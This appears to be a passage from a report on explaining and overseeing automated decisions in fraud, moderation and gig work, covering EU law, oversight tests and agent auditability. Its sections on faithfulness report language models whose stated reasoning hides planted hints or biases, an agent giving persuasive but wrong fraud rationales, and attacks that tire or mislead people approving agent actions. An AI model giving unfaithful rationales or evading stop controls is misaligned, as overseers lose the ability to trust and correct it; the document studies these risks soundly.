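Explanations can help when they give people information they wouldn't otherwise have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments on judging text. All three kinds of explanation helped people detect deceptive writing, but they added little when people judged whether a review was positive, which readers can easily do by themselves. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that fraud analysts already recognise the signals their model uses, in which case an attribution gives them no new information.

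Other formats might tell analysts more. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated explanations that traced the path of the money higher than lists of features. A path can include accounts the analyst hasn't looked at, so it could plausibly help. But the fraud experiments found that people can rate an explanation highly without making better decisions.

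### Reasons written by language models

A language model can explain its decision in full sentences, which are easier to read than a bar chart. Sharma tested an agent that investigated payments the fraud model could not classify with confidence. The agent could look up the payment, the fraud model's score and SHAP values, other payments linked to the accounts, and similar past cases. It then gave a verdict and a written rationale.

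On a sample with equal numbers of frauds and honest payments, the agent was right in 65.0 per cent of cases, compared with 71.7 per cent for a threshold on the fraud model's score. When the two disagreed, the agent usually replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. It gave a coherent rationale each time, so an analyst who judged the verdicts by how well they read would have had no warning of the errors. The payments were simulated and there was only one agent, so the gap may be different elsewhere.

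In content moderation, people may write or generate the reasons for a decision long after it was made. Ranucci and colleagues describe work by Aspromonte and colleagues, who used language models to explain platforms' statements of reasons by finding relevant passages in the platforms' terms. This could help a user understand which rule a notice refers to. It can't establish why the platform removed the post, because the model has access to the notice and the terms but not to the classifier's inputs or the moderator's thinking. If the terms are long enough, the model could probably find a plausible rule even for a mistaken removal.

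### Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the output. A false explanation can be very convincing, so researchers test faithfulness by changing something and observing the result.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common test that uses planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option. If the model switches to the professor's option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

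Suppose the model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the professor in 60 of those cases, which makes its faithfulness on this test 30 per cent. As in the replay experiments, researchers also need a control, so they repeat the questions without the hint. If 20 answers move to the hinted options by chance, about 20 of the 200 switches may have had nothing to do with the professor.

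Researchers can also alter the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same after researchers remove most of the reasoning, the model probably didn't need the part they removed. The results vary with the model and the task, so a good result on school-style questions is weak evidence about a moderation queue.

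Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their explanations appear to be more faithful than those of other models but are still incomplete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, across 12 such models and six kinds of hint, the intermediate reasoning acknowledged the hint in 87.5 per cent of cases and the final answer in only 28.6 per cent. The count relied on keywords, so it includes cases where the model mentioned a hint without relying on it. Even so, an operator who stores only the final answer is likely to lose information that the reasoning contained.

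*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also gave misleading reasons in response to ordinary questions without planted hints. Some had a consistent bias towards certain answers and justified each one on other grounds. The paper warns that choosing the best of many generated answers could favour polished reasoning that is wrong. A platform that generated ten rationales for a removal and sent the user the most persuasive one would run the same risk.

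A long rationale does not necessarily reflect how a model reached its decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. A rationale for a difficult calculation may therefore deserve more trust than one for a post that the model could classify without reasoning.

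Researchers disagree about how much the hint test proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. A hint might lead a model to consider a fact it had overlooked, and the reasoning might then faithfully describe that fact. A model may also mention the hint at the end without having used it. The paper's experiments used small models with at most eight billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest current ones.

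Operators can run a similar test on their own pipelines. If a moderation model removes a post and cites an insult in the last line, they can delete the insult and run the post through the model 20 times. If the model still removes it every time, the insult wasn't necessary for the decision. Another part of the post may also have been enough to trigger removal, or the stated reason may have been false, and further deletions can help show which. Operators should also add details that ought not to matter, such as the author's follower count, and check whether they change the decision without appearing in the rationale.

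### What EU law requires firms to explain

Firms often have to give reasons for automated decisions, whether or not their tools can produce reliable ones. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform's statement of reasons must name the legal or contractual ground for the restriction and explain why that ground applied. The explanation must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Ranucci and colleagues point out that the law sets no benchmark for this, so platforms decide how much detail is enough.

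Attribution can help by marking the words or the part of an image that raised a classifier's score. It can't identify the contractual ground unless the platform has linked the classifier's output to a particular rule. A model trained to recognise "harmful content" gives a single score for that category, even if the platform's terms divide it into six prohibitions. No tool can make a vague rule precise, either. Ranucci and colleagues cite a study that matched 100 of TikTok's statements to clauses in its terms and found that both were often broad. Another study they cite found that nearly half the platforms it examined gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category label.

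For decisions based on personal data, the main ruling is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her equal weight. An Austrian court found this insufficient, and another court later asked the Court of Justice what exactly the firm had to provide.

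The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the firm used and how it used them. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The firm must provide an understandable explanation even if its system is complex.

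The court suggested that a firm might meet the standard by telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual does this directly. For the declined card payment, the bank could say that it would have approved the same payment from a known device. It isn't clear, though, that one declined payment is significant enough to fall under the ruling. Shapley values could show which data mattered, if the bank explained them in plain words.

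An explanation tool alone cannot show what was "actually applied". The firm also needs a full decision record, and it has to be sure that no later step would have changed the outcome. In the Austrian case, the information that Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer suggested that she was creditworthy, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found the opposite. The court held that, if so, the firm had to explain the difference. An attribution of the favourable score would not have helped her understand the refusal.

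A firm that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. The same procedure applies to information about other people. A bank that expects a counterfactual to help thieves could ask for protection, but under this ruling it couldn't assume it would always get it.

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, delivery workers who get their jobs through an app will also be entitled to an explanation of decisions that an automated system makes or supports, and to written reasons when a platform suspends their account or refuses to pay them. Because the duty covers decisions that a system only supports, a platform can't avoid it by having a manager approve the software's proposal. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Parekh and Bell, in *EU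 Platform Work Directive*, describe uncertainty over how they will do it, and CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had not yet started.

Explaining how software allocates delivery work may require information about other workers. In the earlier example of three drivers, the software sent Ana east mainly because Ben was much faster in the north than in the east. If Ana asked for an explanation, one that listed only data about her would leave out that reason.

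Using only Ana's data, the platform could tell her that she would have got the northern round if she could finish it in under 20 minutes instead of 50. That is correct but useless, since she probably can't drive that fast. It would be more informative to tell her that she would have got it if Ben could finish the eastern round in under 50 minutes instead of 80, but that would disclose a colleague's performance. The platform could instead tell her that sending her north would have added 30 minutes to the team's total. This explains the decision without naming Ben, although in a team of three she could probably guess.

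## Judging whether an operator sees enough

An auditor, regulator or board member who asks whether staff can see and control a pipeline will usually receive documents, such as a decision map, a monitoring policy and a list of people who may stop the software. These documents describe what ought to happen, and the five tests below can show whether it does. The pass marks are illustrative and would suit a large payment company. A board should set stricter ones where mistakes do more harm.

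| Test | What the tester does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trace random cases | Follows 60 cases from arrival to result, and 60 results back to their arrival | Staff produce every trace in full within a day |
| Plant known faults | Introduces 20 faults without warning the people on duty | Staff discover at least 19 within the time limit and raise no more than two false alarms |
| Order a live stop | Chooses a component and tells the duty staff to stop it | It stops within five minutes, and staff can list every unfinished case |
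| Run a manual shift | Has people work a full shift without the software | They reach the rate in the firm's own plan, and no urgent case is late |
| Check a public claim | Picks a published statement and asks for the records behind it | The firm supplies records that support it within five working days |

### Tracing cases in both directions

Forward traces start from a list of everything that entered the pipeline, so they reveal cases that disappeared. At TD Bank, they would have shown that domestic ACH transfers never reached the monitoring system. Backward traces start from results, preferably in another firm's records, and reveal actions that nobody validly requested. At Knight, a tester who followed one of the 212 customer orders until it was filled would have seen nothing wrong, but starting from a random trade that morning would very probably have led to an order that had already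 been filled.

The tester should choose the cases, because staff may pick ones they know are complete. If all 60 traces in one direction are complete, the 3/n rule puts the true share of incomplete traces below about 5 per cent.

Traces of AI agents need more detail. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote a report on managing agents to accompany the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities. They define auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it works and afterwards. Developers should record each input, tool call and result, along with the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. When several agents share a task, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records linked.

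The companion report treats legibility, whether people can understand the agent's decisions, as a separate principle. A tester can check it by giving a trace to someone who didn't build the system and asking them what happened to the case. Neither principle has a pass mark. The reasoning recorded in the trace may also not be the agent's real reason.

### Timing how long staff take to find planted faults

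The tester agrees on a list of faults with one senior engineer, who can undo them, and then introduces them at random times over several weeks. The faults might include the blank fields and late supplier data suggested earlier for testing monitors, an outdated model, or a monitor that reads the wrong table. To protect customers, the tester can use made-up payments that nobody will settle, or run the faults in a copy of the pipeline that feeds a second set of the team's usual screens.

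Suppose staff discover 14 of the 20 faults, a detection rate of 70 per cent. With so few faults, the simple margin of error used earlier for large samples is unreliable. A better 95 per cent interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.70, n is 20 and z is 1.96. This gives roughly 48 to 85 per cent, so the staff may miss half of all such faults or only one in seven. If they found 56 of 80, the rate would still be 70 per cent, but the interval would narrow to between 59 and 79 per cent. Even the pass mark of 19 out of 20 establishes only that the true rate is probably above 76 per cent.

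The time limit should depend on how much harm the board will accept. In the earlier example, a fault wrongly declined 345 payments a minute. If the board accepts at most 10,000 wrong declines from one fault, staff have 29 minutes to notice the fault and stop it. If they need seven of those minutes to decide on a response and apply it, they have 22 minutes to notice. If they found only nine of the 14 faults that quickly, their detection rate within the limit is nine out of all 20 faults, or 45 per cent, with an interval from 26 to 66 per cent. An average discovery time for the 14 would make the team look faster than it is, because it leaves out the six faults that nobody found.

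The mix of faults also affects the result. Suppose ten of the 20 faults crashed a program and ten were silent, and staff found all the crashes but only four of the silent faults. A test with only crashes would have given them a perfect score. False alarms also need to be counted, because a team could find all 20 faults by declaring one every hour.

Gaube and colleagues' framework can help explain the misses. They define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Monitoring requires that the right information is available and that people notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires a workable action and people who are able to take it, which includes having permission, skill and willingness.

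Suppose staff missed six faults. Two never appeared on any screen, three triggered alerts that staff overlooked, and staff saw the last one but thought it was normal. The firm then needs a new measurement for the first two, fewer or clearer alerts for the next three, and a written standard for what counts as abnormal for the last. Another dashboard would address only the first two.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of effective oversight. At the lowest level, people can take over when the system fails. At the second, they detect its errors, and at the highest, people and the system together do better than either would alone. Running a shift manually tests the first level and planting faults tests the second, but testing the third requires comparing results with and without the human reviewers.

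Researchers tried their template for documenting oversight in four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The researchers didn't measure whether using the template reduced harm.

### Stopping the pipeline and working without it

To test a live stop, the tester might choose the fraud model for one small country on a quiet morning and time the stop from when the duty manager receives the order. Managers may object that a real stop could hurt customers. That risk is a good reason to start small, but a firm that is afraid to stop one component on a quiet morning has little reason to trust its stop procedure in a crisis.

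Bengio and colleagues want an agent's stop control to work outside the agent's own reasoning, where the agent can't interfere with it. Stopping the agent doesn't undo its earlier actions, so whoever controls the surrounding systems must be able to reverse them. After the stop, the tester should check again for scheduled tasks or helper agents that are still running.

The pass mark for a manual shift comes from the firm's own continuity plan. Suppose the earlier warehouse planned to handle 1,000 orders an hour by hand but manages only 600. After a four-hour outage, the backlog would be 37,600 orders instead of 36,000, which is a small difference. But if 800 urgent orders arrive each hour, 200 of them would have to wait, which could matter a great deal if they are medicines. The tester should therefore count urgent orders separately. At least one test should take place on a night or weekend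 shift.

### Asking for the record behind a claim

Suppose a platform announces that people review every account suspension. It has 2,000 suspensions a day and five reviewers who each work seven hours, which leaves 63 seconds per suspension. The statement may be literally true, but most readers would probably imagine a more thorough review.

The European Commission did a similar calculation for X, which gives paying subscribers a "verified" badge. Human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each account's application, according to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. The Commission considered this too short to verify anyone's identity.

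A firm fails the test if its records don't show whether its claim is true, even if nobody has proved the claim false. It should withdraw the claim or replace it with a narrower one that its records support.

### What regulators and outside auditors examine

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. People must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar means, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties apply to the same high-risk uses as the logging duties, and from the same postponed dates, so they too will not apply to many of the pipelines described so far.

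Gaube and colleagues warn that the legal criteria for oversight are hard to turn into tests. An inspector could confirm that a bank has a stop button without learning whether anyone on the night shift is allowed to press it. The inspector could find that out by having the night shift stop the live system.

The Digital Services Act has already led to large penalties. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the law's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that about 10 per cent of the EU's population visit each month. The companies that run them must assess the risks of their services every year, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit.

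An auditor can disagree publicly with the company it audits. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to introduce site-wide age verification. But in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) caution that the risk and audit reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

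| Company | Date | Fine | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading "verified" badge, inadequate public record of adverts, restricted data access for researchers |
| Temu | May 2026 | €200 million | Risk assessment based on general information about online shopping |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550 million | Inadequate assessment and reduction of the risk of illegal products |

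The AliExpress case is the most useful for judging what operators can see. According to PPC Land (2026), the Commission found that AliExpress had overestimated how well its detection system worked and hadn't checked whether it had enough moderators for the workload. AliExpress relied on a single indicator, which didn't properly measure whether illegal products appeared or reappeared in a similar form. The Commission's own tests found many illegal products still in circulation, some of which AliExpress had recommended or advertised to shoppers before removing them.

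Some products stayed online for weeks after AliExpress had detected them, and stores it had penalised kept trading. Tracing a few dozen detected products forward would probably have exposed both problems. *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, similarly advises companies to sample their own enforcement and check whether penalised sellers have gone.

Two further cases are still at a preliminary stage. In November 2026, the European Commission objected that Temu penalised single stores instead of the traders behind them, and that product test reports often went unchecked (Rijo, 2026, *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%*). In December, it raised similar objections to how Meta protects users from scam adverts, which had been shown billions of times in the EU (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

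The Commission doesn't always publish its full decisions, which limits what other companies can learn from these cases. The X decision became public when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. Smaller platforms answer to national authorities and may face much less scrutiny. Germany's authority opened proceedings on 1.3 per cent of complaints in its first full year and issued no fines, according to PPC Land.

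Banks face different examinations under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires most of them to test the systems behind their important functions at least once a year, report major incidents and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors also select some firms for simulated attacks on live systems, normally every three years. DORA comes closest to requiring the live stop and the manual shift. A bank could still do well in these tests while its fraud model ran without interruption and wrongly declined customers.

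American bank supervisors address that risk in their guidance on models, which they revised in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and isn't binding. The FDIC, one of the three supervisors, said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). KPMG (2026) explains that supervisors can still criticize a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

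The banking regulators' new guidance on model risk covers conventional AI models but excludes generative and agentic ones, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank's fraud model would be covered, but an agent that releases the payments the model has held would not. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on generative and agentic AI.

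### Whether overseers only absorb blame

Passing all these tests costs money, and people disagree about how much human visibility is worth paying for. Gaube and colleagues draw on Ben Green's 2022 argument that policies requiring human oversight can create an illusion of control. They also draw on Madeleine Clare Elish, who described in 2019 how the person closest to a failure may take the blame for designers' and managers' choices. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

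Both arguments depend on overseers lacking time, information or authority. They often do lack these, but a firm can give a duty manager permission to stop a model, and can plant faults to find out what information the manager lacks. Time is harder to provide, because nobody can judge a card payment in the second it takes. For such payments, whoever set the thresholds and approved the safeguards should be responsible.

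The EU also imposed its recent fines on companies, not on their moderators. The X decision names Elon Musk personally, as the controlling owner. But a company that pays a fine can still blame its staff internally. A board could read the company's last ten incident reports and check whether each person blamed had the information and permission to act at the time.

### Whether good results are enough

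Another view is that results matter more than sight of the process wherever automation outperforms people. Meta's plan to reduce human review in areas that are easy to automate fits this view, and adding reviewers can indeed make results worse. Suppose a model makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2 per cent wrong. Reviewers correct 30 per cent of the 2,000 mistakes but wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the 98,000 correct decisions. That leaves 1,400 old mistakes and adds 980 new ones, for a total of 2,380. With p as the model's error rate, s as the share of mistakes reviewers catch and f as the share of correct decisions they overturn, review reduces the number of errors only if

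p·s > (1 − p)·f

This argument assumes that the firm can measure its results. A parcel carrier usually can, because customers soon complain about missing parcels. AliExpress had an indicator too, but it measured the wrong thing. A bank rarely finds out which of the payments it refused were legitimate.

The bank could estimate how many of the payments it flags are legitimate by approving a random sample of them. Suppose it flags 100,000 payments a day as suspected fraud and approves 100 of them. If 20 turn out to be fraudulent, at €100 each, the experiment costs €2,000 a day and shows that 80 per cent of the flagged payments were legitimate, give or take eight points. A bank couldn't do this with suspected sanctions breaches, because approving even one such payment may be illegal.

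### Whether rare failures change the answer

Operators can learn little about rare disasters from ordinary days' results, even accurate ones. If a model has run for 1,000 days without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent a day, or about one a year. Shared suppliers make such disasters worse. Suppose ten banks each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious model failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, all ten banks will almost never have one in the same year. If the banks share one model that fails for everyone at once, the chance that all ten are hit in a given year is 1 per cent, although the average number of failures per bank is the same. An operator couldn't tell the two situations apart from any one bank's past results, but could with a decision map that named the supplier.

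Operators who can see the process may still fail to foresee a failure. Google's engineers had full access to the code that caused the June 2025 outage, and the defect behind Microsoft's outage ran for more than three months before it did any harm. Visibility probably helps more with recovery. If an outage costs €1 million an hour and happens once in ten years, records that shorten it from six hours to four are worth about €200,000 a year. They would be worth twice as much if the outage happened every five years, but the bank can't tell from a few years without one which estimate is right.

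For some firms, a second supplier or an automatic limit on losses may be a better use of the money. Those safeguards also need testing, since a fallback that has never been used may not work.

### Costs to privacy, security and speed

When staff can see more, customers often have less privacy. An auditor who traces 120 random payments sees what 120 people bought, unless the firm hides their identifying details. A count of misrouted parcels reveals nothing about any individual, so a carrier should use such counts where they are enough. Gaube and colleagues raise the same concern about people who oversee patients' conversations with AI.

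Oversight tools can also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues report Google's warning that logs may contain sensitive inputs and therefore need protection. They also describe work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks that tire the people who approve an agent's actions or show them harmless-looking summaries. Similarly, someone who stole a duty manager's password could use the stop control to shut the service down. Requiring a second person to confirm the stop would make this harder, but if confirmation added three minutes, the fault in the earlier example would wrongly decline about 1,000 more payments.

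Approvals can slow an agent until it is no longer useful. If an agent takes 200 actions and a person spends one minute approving each, the approvals take more than three hours. If only five of the actions are irreversible and the person approves just those, the approvals take five minutes.

Bengio and colleagues favour relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. They cite measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupted them more often. These users may have been overseeing the agents differently, though the frequency of interruptions doesn't show whether they stopped the right actions. An agent's good record with €20 refunds is also weak evidence of how it would handle a €50,000 one. A firm could therefore relax approval requirements for small refunds and keep them for large ones.
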